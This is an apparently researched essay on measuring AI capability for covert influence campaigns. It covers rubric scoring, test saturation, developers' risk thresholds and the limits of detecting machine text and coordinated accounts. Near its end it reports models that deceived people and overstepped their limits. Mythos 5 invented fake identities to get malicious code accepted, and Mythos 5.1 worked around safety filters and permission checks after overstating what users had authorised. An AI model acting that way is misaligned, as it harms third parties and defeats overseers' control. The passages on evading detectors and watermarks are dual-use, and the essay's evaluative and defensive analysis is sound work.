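A score of 24 out of 32 doesn't necessarily mean the model has done three-quarters of the harm, because some steps are useless without others. If the harbour campaign's model chooses its audience well and writes good posts but never manages to open an account, no resident will see the posts. A rubric that adds up points would still give it credit for the audience and the posts.

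The share of steps a model completes can overstate its chance of completing a whole campaign, and the gap grows with the number of steps that have to succeed. Suppose a campaign needs ten steps, and the model has a 90% chance of completing each, independently of the rest. On average it will complete nine, for a score of 90%, but it will complete all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Anthropic's own judgements fit this pattern. Mythos Preview met 59.5% of the criteria for voter suppression, yet *Agentic Influence Campaigns* reports that the model could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself, coordinate content delivery or carry out social engineering at scale. Outside evaluators agreed. A model can evidently meet more than half of the criteria without these abilities, which are central to astroturfing. Three months later, Opus 5 earned 81% of the points for polarization, and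 Anthropic still expected it to need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign.

A low score can understate the risk. Real operations can skip steps, as Spamouflage did, so a model might lose points for failing at something a working campaign could do without. A person can also do the steps that the model can't. If the model can't open accounts, the shipping company's manager can open them in an afternoon and leave the rest to the model. The number of gaps and the difficulty of filling them matter most for an attacker willing to do a little work, but a total score doesn't show either, since two models with 24 points could have entirely different gaps.

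Testers could deal with much of this by publishing a score for each stage of the campaign, or by marking some items as essential and reporting how often a run completes all of them. They could also count how many times a person has to step in to keep a campaign going. Of these measures, the count would reflect autonomy most directly, because it separates a model that needs help once from one that needs it every day.

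#### Whether the score covers concealment

Anthropic hasn't published the rubric items for the July test, and the published descriptions of the test don't establish that any item measures concealment. Some may well do so, because Anthropic based the rubric on real operators' methods, and hiding is a large part of what they do.

The simulated platforms test concealment indirectly. If they ban accounts that behave suspiciously, a careless campaign will lose accounts and probably points. But bans depend on the platforms' rules, which are also unpublished, and avoiding a ban is much easier than escaping an investigator who compares all the accounts at once. A model could repeat the French agency's mistake of publishing matching articles within minutes of each other and still score highly if neither the rubric nor the platforms' rules penalized it.

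A score of 29.5 therefore can't show that the campaign would have gone unnoticed. To find out, a tester would have to mix the finished campaign with some genuine accounts and see whether a detector, meaning any person, program or team looking for campaign material, can tell them apart.

### When models reach the top of the scale

Anthropic drew no firm conclusion about Mythos 5.1, both because the audience was simulated and because the test appeared to be saturated. A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. No model had scored above 26 in July, but the redesigned test appeared to have become saturated in less than six weeks.

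The test can be called saturated even though Mythos 5.1 was still 2.5 points short of the maximum in one scenario and 3.5 short in the other, because the highest score a model can realistically get may be below 32. An early ban can make some items impossible to complete, and the grader will sometimes fail to award a point the model has earned. If the rubric had 32 one-point items and the grader got 5% of them wrong, a flawless campaign would score 30.4 on average, and the test couldn't measure improvement beyond that.

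Measured differences between models also shrink near the maximum score. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. That result could reflect a small difference in ability, a large one that the scoring scale is too short to capture, or chance. Comparisons over time have the same problem, because a model that has already earned 29 points can gain at most three more, however much it improves.

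A saturated capability test gives only a lower bound, and that bound applies only inside the simulation. Mythos 5.1 can do at least roughly what the largest simulated operation requires, but it might also manage one with ten times as many personas, or fail at one that is only slightly larger.

Anthropic had already seen a benchmark saturate in its work on prompt injection. It retired Agent Red Teaming after its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and replaced it with a benchmark that has more varied and realistic scenarios. A top score on Agent Red Teaming meant that the models had resisted nearly every attack in the test, though newer attacks might still have worked. Saturation in the campaign test is less reassuring, because it means that the model did nearly everything the tester could think to ask, and it leaves the developer with less idea of how far the ability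 extends.

The quickest way to raise the scale's ceiling would be to add a larger operation, which would probably separate the models' scores again for a while. But it might mostly measure bookkeeping, and a model that can keep track of three hundred personas is not necessarily better at winning anyone's trust.

Neither of the cards with scores out of 32 includes human scores on the same test, which would help readers interpret the models' results. Experienced investigators or campaign staff could run the simulated operation with the same tools without deceiving a real audience. If they averaged 20 points, a model with 29.5 would be well ahead of skilled people at this task. If they reached 32 without much trouble, the high model scores would mainly show that the task was easy.

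## Deciding when a score counts as a dangerous finding

To decide how to respond to a score of 29.5 out of 32, a developer needs a *capability threshold*, a level of ability, set in advance, at which it has said that stronger precautions are needed. Setting the level early matters because a company with a finished model to sell has a strong motive to interpret any result as reassuring.

### Anthropic's two tiers

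Anthropic sets its thresholds for manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic also uses the framework to follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation as a risk. Its inclusion there is probably the main reason the framework has tiers for manipulation.

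Anthropic defines Tier 1 as the ability to automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that normally requires several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run deceptive influence operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It can also build relationships and exploit trust by itself, and change what people believe over the long term without their noticing.

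The percentage of steps a model automates depends on how the tester divides the campaign into steps. Suppose one tester divides the harbour campaign into four: opening accounts, writing posts, choosing an audience and adjusting the plan. A model that can do only the first two automates 50% of the steps, just short of Tier 1. If a second tester splits opening accounts into finding a phone number, finding an email address and registering, the same model automates four of six steps, or 67%, and reaches Tier 1.

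Oversight is just as hard to count. If the shipping company's manager spends 30 seconds approving each of 200 posts in a week, that takes 100 minutes, about 4% of a 40-hour week. This is well within the 10% limit if oversight is measured in hours, but a human still approved every post. Anthropic's published definition of the tiers doesn't specify whether to count hours or decisions.

### What a simulation can say about Tier 2

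Tier 2 combines several claims, and a simulated social network provides much better evidence for some than for others.

| Claim about the model | Evidence that would establish it | What a simulation can show |
|---|---|---|
| It runs the operation from start to finish | A record of every stage, from acquiring accounts to revising the plan | Most of it, for platforms like the simulated ones |
| It targets people systematically | A chosen audience, with messages to match | The choice, but not whether it suits real people |
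| It needs less than 10% human oversight | A count of human interventions, with a fixed definition | All of it, once somebody defines the count |
| It deceives | Investigators and targets who can't tell who is behind the campaign | The attempt |
| It builds relationships and exploits trust | People who come to trust a persona and act on that trust | The attempt |
| It changes beliefs for the long term | Surveys before, just after and weeks later, with a comparison group | Very little |
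| Its targets don't notice | Interviews about why people changed their minds | Very little |

Anthropic's test measures fairly well whether the model needs human oversight. The model works alone, apart from an occasional message changing its orders, so a nearly complete campaign is direct evidence that it can work unsupervised on those platforms.

Trust is harder to test in simulation. The student persona might spend three weeks chatting with a young tenant about rent, then ask her to bring her neighbours to a rally. The harness can record that the model planned this and chose a plausible moment to ask. But a simulated tenant risks nothing by agreeing, while a real one would have to give up an evening and vouch for a stranger to people she knows.

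Lasting belief change is even harder to simulate, because between conversations a simulated person doesn't talk to a sceptical sister or forget half of what they read. Their new opinion may last only as long as the software keeps the old posts in the prompt, which doesn't show how long a real person would hold it.

A model must meet all parts of the definition to reach Tier 2. A poor score in the simulation can therefore rule Tier 2 out, since a model that can't run a campaign fails the definition however good it is at winning trust. But even a perfect 32 couldn't establish Tier 2, because the simulation doesn't test the claims about trust and belief. Once models score near the maximum, the simulation can neither rule Tier 2 out nor confirm it.

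### The "inconclusive" verdict on Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. Anthropic accepted that the model had the operational ability to run influence campaigns. It still classified the Tier 2 result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated targets, whereas Tier 2 depends partly on outcomes that only people can experience.

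Anthropic didn't give the range with its verdict, and the earlier results make it hard to guess. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was well short of being able to run an autonomous operation, yet Mythos 5.1 scored only 2.5 points higher on polarization. Perhaps the boundary lies in that gap, or Anthropic gave the voter suppression scenario more weight, or it relied on its reading of the campaigns as well as the totals.

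Thresholds in other areas have the same problem. In November, Mowshowitz reviewed the biology results for Mythos 5.2 and agreed that the model hadn't crossed Anthropic's upper threshold, but asked what higher number would have triggered it. According to AiNews, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on catastrophic risks, it said that deciding when a model has crossed a threshold was one of the things that had proved hard in practice.

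#### The case for "inconclusive"

The verdict follows from the definition of Tier 2, which includes claims about people. Nobody had tested the model on people, so a developer that announced the threshold as crossed would be claiming something it hadn't measured. Real campaigns also give reason to doubt that executing a campaign well is enough to influence people. For example, the French agency's fake news sites drew little response from readers.

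False alarms also do harm. If a developer relies on partial evidence to declare a threshold crossed, and the feared harm doesn't appear, its staff and the public may take the next declaration less seriously. Precautions against manipulation could also get in the way of much lawful work. Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to the version of its strongest model with looser biology and cybersecurity safeguards. That restriction is tolerable because few users need help with dangerous pathogens, but far more people have a legitimate reason to ask for a persuasive leaflet.

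#### The case against

Both of Anthropic's reasons are about weaknesses in the test, and neither is evidence that the model falls short of Tier 2. A model just below the threshold would probably score at the top of the scale, as would one just above it or far beyond it. If a developer always treats a threshold as uncrossed when the evidence is weak, it also has less incentive to build a stronger test.

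A test can be inconclusive and still change the odds. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance its model is over the threshold. Suppose also that a model over the threshold would get a top score 95% of the time, and that a model under it would do so 40% of the time, because the scale is too short. After a top score, the chance that the model is over the threshold is:

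(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 37%

After a lower score, it would have been about 2%. Whether 37% is enough to justify precautions depends on the cost of each mistake. If leaving out precautions that turn out to be necessary is nine times as costly as taking ones that turn out to be unnecessary, the developer should act at any probability above 10%:

p × 9 > (1 − p) × 1, so p > 0.1

These figures are invented, and someone who thinks precautions against manipulation would badly obstruct ordinary political speech could choose a ratio that gives the opposite answer. But the calculation shows why a developer doesn't need to be sure a model has crossed a threshold before acting as if it had.

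Anthropic already makes some allowance for uncertainty elsewhere. It judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the upper biology threshold, acknowledged some uncertainty, and released the public version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. On cybersecurity, it chose a wider safety margin, knowing that its filters would block some harmless requests. On manipulation, it said it was still improving its mitigations, but did not specify in the verdict which ones or whether they matched what Tier 2 would require.

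Anthropic's label fairly describes the evidence, but the case for precaution is stronger. The company could call the result inconclusive and still apply Tier 2 precautions until a better test showed that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. The fully trained model refused both scenarios, which lowers the immediate risk. But a capability threshold exists partly in case refusals fail, so refusals can't be the main reason for concluding that the model hasn't crossed it.

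#### Testing people takes longer than releasing models

If Anthropic's planned replacement test is to measure lasting belief change directly, researchers will have to follow participants long enough to see whether the change lasts, but Anthropic releases models quickly. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. A study that began on September 1 and followed participants for three months would have ended after Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 were released.

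Developers could handle this by studying people's reactions to one model in depth, then using quicker tests to check whether later models are more capable. The quicker tests would need to leave room for higher scores, which the current one doesn't.

Access to the newest model still depends on other risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable, the version open to everyone, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations working in those two fields can apply for Mythos.

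### Where other rules draw the line

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation, covering models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. A comparison of safety frameworks by the software vendor Future AGI lists harmful manipulation among the misuse risks in the April 2026 version, which also introduced Tracked Capability Levels to give an earlier signal. The framework calls for a mitigation plan for each critical level, though Future AGI judges its commitments less concrete than those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

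Google DeepMind's level is defined by changes in people, while much of Anthropic's Tier 2 is about how the operation runs, so a model could reach one and not the other. A chatbot that talks a finance minister out of a sound decision in one long conversation could meet Google DeepMind's description without fake accounts or a campaign. A model that manages three hundred personas but convinces nobody would not meet it. Google DeepMind has run experiments with human participants, which is the right kind of evidence for this level.

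OpenAI used to have a threshold of this kind and dropped it. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models on persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion and said OpenAI would track a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of covert influence operations.

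This argument has some merit. Campaigns usually work slowly, which gives platforms and journalists time to respond, and the verdict on Mythos 5.1 suggests that OpenAI was right to worry about measurement. But some effects can't be undone. If the harbour company wins its referendum by deception and builds its cranes, exposing the campaign a year later won't bring back the old shoreline. OpenAI's alternatives to a threshold are usage rules and investigations, which respond to what customers do with a model, whereas a threshold commits the developer to respond to the model's capabilities before any customer has access to it.

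Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did in 2025, face the question again. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, turned the Code's requirements into a template for companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that a developer must always assess, along with cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it covers both the harbour campaign and the finance minister.

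A developer that follows the template defines risk tiers for each of the four, states the precautions for each tier, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds precautions and assesses the risk again. The safety margin depends on how uncertain the assessment is, which would tend to favour caution when a test is inconclusive. The developer must also always have at least one tier beyond what its current models can do. Anthropic has two tiers for manipulation, so if it concluded that a model had reached Tier 2, it would need to define a third to follow the template.

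The Code doesn't prescribe the tiers. For cyber attacks, METR suggests a tier for models that can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two testers could disagree about which challenges to include, but they would know what to measure. An equivalent tier for influence campaigns might cover models that can, half the time, evade an independent investigator while running an operation that would take an experienced team a month. Testers would have to time some human teams before they could apply that threshold.

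### Capability, safeguard and propensity findings

Findings from capability, safeguard and propensity tests each need different evidence, and the developer has something different to fix in each case, although news reports may call any of them "dangerous".

A capability finding should come from a helpful-only model that testers have worked hard to get the best performance from, because a weak test underestimates what a determined operator could achieve. It needs repeated runs and a count of how often a person had to help. For a definition like Tier 2, it also needs evidence from people. The finding doesn't mean that anybody has misused the model or that the released version would do the same, so the developer's response is to strengthen the safeguards against misuse or hold back the release. In its example for cyber attacks, METR would have the developer verify customers' identities before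 giving them access to advanced abilities. A similar check for manipulation might cover tools that manage many social media accounts at once, but not ordinary writing help.

A safeguard finding requires a request to the finished model that should have failed but didn't, along with checks that the trick works again and that the answer would help a real operator. A single failure may mean little. Without its chat website's safety instructions, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of the 300 harmful election requests in Anthropic's test set, or all but about one. A failure that anybody can repeat with a simple change of wording would be far more serious than ten that depended on luck.

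The developer can then retrain the model, change its instructions, add a filter or close the accounts involved. When Anthropic found real operators misusing Claude in 2026, it disrupted their activity, used the cases to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. None of the misuse in that report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, except for one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. The report therefore can't show what a real operator would achieve with a model that scores in the Tier 2 range. The same safeguard failure would be worse in such a model because the operator would get more help from it.

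The evidence for a propensity finding is a record of what the model did after an ordinary instruction and whether it could have finished the task honestly. One well-documented case is enough to show that the behaviour is possible. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that during an outside cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 created fake identities to get malicious code accepted on a public site for software developers. Anthropic rated the behaviour as severe. Inventing people to win strangers' trust is also a large part of influence campaigns, although this case was not one.

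Estimating how often such behaviour occurs requires large-scale monitoring. In internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety filters or permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, which could still mean nearly 100 per million.

Blocking an account does not fix behaviour that comes from the model itself, so the developer has to look for the cause. After several incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic investigated, published its findings and arranged for METR to do its own review, initially for eight weeks. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these disclosures.

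The investigation found that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. This makes every propensity test harder to interpret, because a model may act differently depending on whether it believes the situation is real. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make a manipulative model behave well, or make an otherwise careful one reckless because it thinks no real person can be hurt. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2 contained internal signs that such awareness had shaped one of the model's choices, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

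## Can a single generated message be told from a human one?

The smallest test of concealment is whether a reader or program can tell that a model wrote one of a campaign's posts, such as the crane operator's message about wages.

Whether a generated message can be told from a human one depends on which detector is used, how much information it has about the generating model, and how many mistakes its user will accept. Researchers usually express that tolerance as a *false positive rate*, the share of human-written messages that the detector wrongly flags.

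Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, show how much the result can vary. They had language models write tweets on 11 divisive topics, including Brexit, abortion and the war in Ukraine, and mixed them with real tweets from before March 2022. They used both ordinary models and versions trained further on real tweets to pick up the style. The table gives the share of tweets that each detector labelled correctly, where guessing would score about 50%.

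| Detector | Ordinary GPT-4o | GPT-4o trained further on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| People (250 across both tests) | 61.2% | 53.9% |
| GPTZero, a commercial program | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Classifier trained on the same model's output | 99.9% | 71.6% |

GPTZero could not detect the tweets in the last column, but the classifier did much better than chance on them. The researchers had trained it on tweets from the same model that wrote the test tweets, which a real platform would not have. When they trained it on tweets from the ordinary GPT-4o instead, its accuracy fell to about 50%. With tweets from a model closely related to the further-trained one, it reached 69%. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection isn't feasible if the operator keeps the exact model private. That seems a little strong for this classifier, although 69% is still far too low to act on.

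Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a detector makes. A classifier that is right 72% of the time might flag 720 of 1,000 machine-written tweets and 280 of 1,000 human ones. A platform that suspended the flagged accounts would suspend more than a quarter of the real people it checked. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a tweet would reduce that error, but the platform would then miss more machine-written tweets. A claim that a detector catches every machine-written message means little without a false positive rate, because a program that flags every message would also catch them all.

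### How well people do

Participants in that study made 7,000 judgements. Their accuracy on the more human-like tweets was 53.9%, only slightly better than chance.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that participants recognized only 43.0% of the posts that a model had altered. This figure shouldn't be compared with 50%, because participants could also answer that they didn't know. They called about 22% of the human posts AI-altered, roughly half the rate for posts that really were, so they could partly distinguish the two. They mostly assumed a human author unless a post gave them a reason not to, which helps an operator.

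Detection rates also varied by model. Participants recognized 48.9% of the posts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had altered but only 37.2% of those altered by Gemma3:4b, a much smaller model, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at passing as human.

Longer texts don't necessarily help untrained readers. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news texts written by journalists or by one of six models. Their ratings of the human and AI texts overlapped almost completely, and they did not reliably identify any of the models. In another experiment, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, some participants read AI-written policy messages with no stated author. Of those participants, 31% thought an AI had written the messages, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure.

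Some people do much better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who were told after each answer whether they were right reached 65.1% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for those who got no feedback. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) found that non-experts were close to chance on 60 articles, half of them machine-written, while five experts were highly accurate. Those experts had whole articles to read, so they might do less well with a tweet.

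A warning can help as much as training. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found only two studies of text in which people beat 50%. In one of them, participants warned that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned. A tenant scrolling past the crane operator's post has had neither warning nor training, so the results near chance are probably a better guide to what she would notice. An investigator who already suspects the account is more like the experts.

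Seeing more of an account doesn't guarantee a better guess either. The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* describes an earlier experiment in which people discussed politics with bots and each other on a private social network. After each four-day round, they tried to identify the bots and were wrong 58% of the time.

### How well programs do

Programs now detect long machine-written texts very well. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and several specialized detectors on more than 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given a simple prompt, caught 97% of the entirely machine-written texts, as did Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the researchers. Of 9,687 English documents reliably known to be written by humans, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

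Models have only recently become good at telling whether a person or a model wrote a text. On a smaller sample, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, from 2024, was right only 55% of the time, while GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Some models can also identify which developer's model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of those from eight other developers.

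A detector might do well on public datasets because they were in its training data, yet fail on text from newer models. So Desai and colleagues tested the detectors on 200 stories that appeared after their training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also tried 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model in the study. The leading models matched Pangram's classification on 93–98% of these, and flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human. Nobody knows for certain who wrote those articles, so some of the apparent false positives may be correct.

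Text that a model has rewritten or polished from a human draft is harder to detect, and the best closed detectors identified it as AI-written in about 77–81% of cases. These figures use each detector's ordinary cut-off, not a fixed false positive rate. They also depend on what counts as AI writing, because the datasets include drafts in which the model changed only about 2% of the words. Many people would call those drafts human. Pangram's definition treats light editing differently, so the researchers didn't score it on this group. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (July 2025) describes a much smaller test, in which three commercial detectors scored 71%, 58% and 52% on 49 samples of reworded text from DeepSeek.

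#### Short posts

The documents in the Desai study averaged 751 words, while the crane operator's post might have 30. A short post gives a detector less text to analyze, and studies of social media show much higher false positive rates.

*A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on Reddit and YouTube comments from 2019, when people almost certainly wrote all of them. The detectors flagged between 9% and 73% of the comments as AI-generated. Even detectors tuned to a 1% false positive rate on their original test data wrongly flagged roughly 9–21% of the general political comments. These tests excluded comments of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) or fewer because the detectors had done even worse on shorter comments in preliminary tests.

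The errors also varied between communities. One detector, RADAR, flagged 40% of comments from a Republican forum and 73% from a forum for Black Twitter users. Dutta and colleagues found that detectors were slightly more likely to flag liberal discussion than conservative discussion, but this varied, and one detector flagged more comments from the Republican forum than from the Democratic one. The detectors in this audit are older than the best ones of late 2026, so its error rates don't apply directly to those. But the audit shows that a false positive rate measured on essays or news can be badly wrong for political comments.

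EditLens, a newer open model developed by Pangram and other researchers, had a similar problem on LinkedIn. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used it in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, excluding posts under 50 words as too short to score. When they checked it on 109,355 posts from before the release of ChatGPT, it classed 6.56% as AI-generated and only 41.9% as human-written, with the rest in between.

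Detectors can also learn patterns specific to one dataset and fail on others. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), two detectors that scored almost perfectly on posts like those in their training data did substantially worse on posts from real bots.

Machine-written messages can sometimes be detected even when they are short, though. In the test with ordinary GPT-4o, whose tweets were longer than human ones and used far more emojis, GPTZero labelled 94.5% of tweets correctly. If the test had equal numbers of human and machine tweets, the false positive rate was at most 11%, which would mean that every mistake was a human tweet labelled as machine-written. A rate of 11% would still be too high for automatic suspensions.

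None of these studies measures how often a detector catches short political posts by a late-2026 model at a fixed, very low false positive rate. The 97% figure is for long documents, and detectors have improved since GPTZero failed on tweets in 2025, so neither result is a good substitute. It is still unknown whether a detector can tell a generated post as short as the crane operator's from a human one.

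### A limit that applies to every detector

Detectors keep improving, but there is a mathematical limit to how well they can perform. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived this limit from the difference between human and machine text.

They measure that difference by the *total variation distance*, or TV. Any rule that sorts posts into two piles puts some share of human posts and some share of the model's posts in the first pile. TV is the largest gap between those two shares that any rule can produce. For example, if 44% of the model's posts and 30% of human posts contain a hashtag, sorting by hashtag gives a gap of 0.14. If no other rule gives a larger gap, TV is 0.14. TV is 0 when humans and the model write every post equally often, and 1 when they never write the same post.

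A detector gives each post a suspicion score and flags every post above some cut-off. The flagged posts form one of these piles, so the share of machine posts in it (the true positive rate) can't exceed the share of human posts in it (the false positive rate) by more than TV:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Lowering a detector's cut-off raises both the share of machine-made posts it catches and the share of human posts it wrongly flags. Plotting the first rate against the second for every cut-off gives a curve. The area under it, the *AUROC*, is the chance that the detector scores a random machine-made post as more likely to be machine-made than a random human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

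The inequality keeps the curve below a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches the top. The area above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so:

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.14, the limit is:

0.5 + 0.14 − 0.0098 ≈ 0.63

Given one machine post and one human post, even the best possible detector would pick out the machine post at most 63% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human posts, it could catch at most 15% of machine posts.

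The theorem takes TV as given and doesn't estimate it for real posts. Sadasivan and colleagues separately assume that TV shrinks as more advanced models imitate human writing. They support this with experiments on artificial sequences and on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Even for GPT-2, there are far too many possible texts to compare directly, so they could only approximate TV by sorting the vocabulary into five groups.

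The same inequality also gives a minimum TV from a detector's performance. If a detector catches 97% of machine texts and wrongly flags 0.01% of human ones, TV must be at least about 0.97 for texts like those, so the limit hardly matters for the long documents in the Desai study. The classifier that scored 71.6% on the further-trained GPT-4o implies a TV of at least about 0.43 if human and machine tweets were equally common, also well above 0.14. A detector's failure doesn't show that TV is low, since a better detector might succeed.

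These results are compatible with the idea that imitation makes detection harder. Developers train chatbots mainly to be helpful assistants, not to write like Twitter users, and a chatbot can become more capable without sounding any more like them. When Dawkins and colleagues trained models on real tweets, detection became much harder. The theorem allows for this, because "human text" can mean the writing of one person or group, and an operator can choose which to imitate.

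The limit applies only to a detector that sees a single text. A detector that can also check the age of the account may exceed it. Pooling evidence over many posts can also raise the limit if the posts are independent, as *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows. Even when the AUROC is low, a detector may catch some of the operator's posts. With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.14, up to 14% of the model's posts could be ones that no human would write, such as a post that still contains the chatbot's offer to revise it. A detector could catch all of those without any false positives.

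### Watermarks

A developer can deliberately increase the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text with a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. In a well-known scheme that Sadasivan and colleagues describe, software uses the previous word to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before the model picks each word. The model then favours green words. Readers don't notice, but a program that can reconstruct the lists counts the green words and flags any text with too many. In a test against human-written news articles, the scheme caught 99.8% of AI text with a false positive rate of 1%.

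This method is also less reliable on short posts. Suppose half the vocabulary is green for each word and a watermarked model picks green words 70% of the time. A typical 30-word post from the model would have 21 green words. A human post of that length would have at least 21 by chance about 2% of the time, so a platform that accepted a false positive rate of at most 1% couldn't flag the model's post. A 300-word human article would almost never have 210 green words by chance.

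A larger problem is that the operator chooses the model. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that watermarks would have to be compulsory for all the major models, since anyone who wants to avoid them can use a model without one. They also found that rewording can weaken a watermark, and that outsiders can learn enough about one to forge it in human-written text. A watermark is therefore useful evidence that a particular model produced a text, but its absence is very weak evidence that a human wrote it. Testers who used the tested model's own watermark to measure detection would overstate a platform's chances of catching an operator who can switch models.

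### Machine-made, false or covert

Even a perfect detector of machine text wouldn't detect influence campaigns, because a message can be machine-made, false or part of a covert campaign in any combination. The harbour referendum could produce all of these posts:

| Post | Machine-made? | False? | Part of a covert campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident asks a chatbot to tidy up an honest post about rent | Yes | No | No |
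| A resident repeats a baseless rumour about the harbour | No | Yes | No |
| An employee of the shipping company types accurate wage figures as the crane operator | No | No | Yes |
| The model invents a quotation from the mayor and posts it as the student | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A machine-text detector would flag the honest resident's message and pass the employee's, which fact-checking would also miss. The detector would probably also have passed most of the copied articles on the Russian think tank's website.

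Experiments have found different results when they test separately whether people can recognize machine-written messages and whether they can recognize false ones. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarizes a study by Spitale and colleagues, in which 697 people judged tweets by GPT-3 and by real users. The participants couldn't tell which tweets were machine-made, but they were good at recognizing false ones, scoring 0.92 out of 1 for those written by humans and 0.89 for those by GPT-3. The study therefore supports the claim that people "can't spot AI disinformation" only if it means that they can't tell a machine wrote it, not that they can't tell it is false.

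AI-generated text is also becoming a weaker sign of a campaign as ordinary people use AI more. EditLens classed 23.16% of the LinkedIn posts from 2025–26 as AI-generated. Some of those are false positives, but the rate is more than three times that for posts from before ChatGPT. Wu and colleagues found that heavy users of AI wrote less about politics than light users did, and many of the LinkedIn authors are presumably promoting their own work under their own names. Some people use a chatbot to write in a second language, and a platform that treated AI text as proof of manipulation would penalize them. To establish that an account belongs to a campaign, an investigator has to find out who controls it and which other accounts work with it, and a single post seldom shows either.

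## Can a whole network of fake accounts be detected?

The accounts in a network have to work together, which gives investigators evidence that a single post doesn't. The crane operator's post about wages may look like any other resident's, but it looks less ordinary if the student always replies within a minute, both accounts were created in the same week, and four other accounts share everything the two of them write. Searching for such patterns is called *coordination detection*.

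### The signals that link accounts

*Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) uses five signals to link accounts on Twitter/X: sharing the same posts, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags, writing similar text, and resharing a post within ten seconds of its appearance. Few people can read a post and decide to reshare it that quickly.

An account's history can also help show whether it is fake. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained classifiers on 2,432 Twitter accounts that people had labelled as human or automated. A classifier that used account age, follower counts and profile details had an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used text. Making the automated accounts' posts look more human weakened only the text classifier. The result may overstate how useful account history is, because 46% of the humans in the data had a verified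 badge and almost none of the automated accounts did. Ordinary residents would be harder to tell apart from fake ones. Katyal also acknowledges that an operator could use stolen accounts or build up accounts over years.

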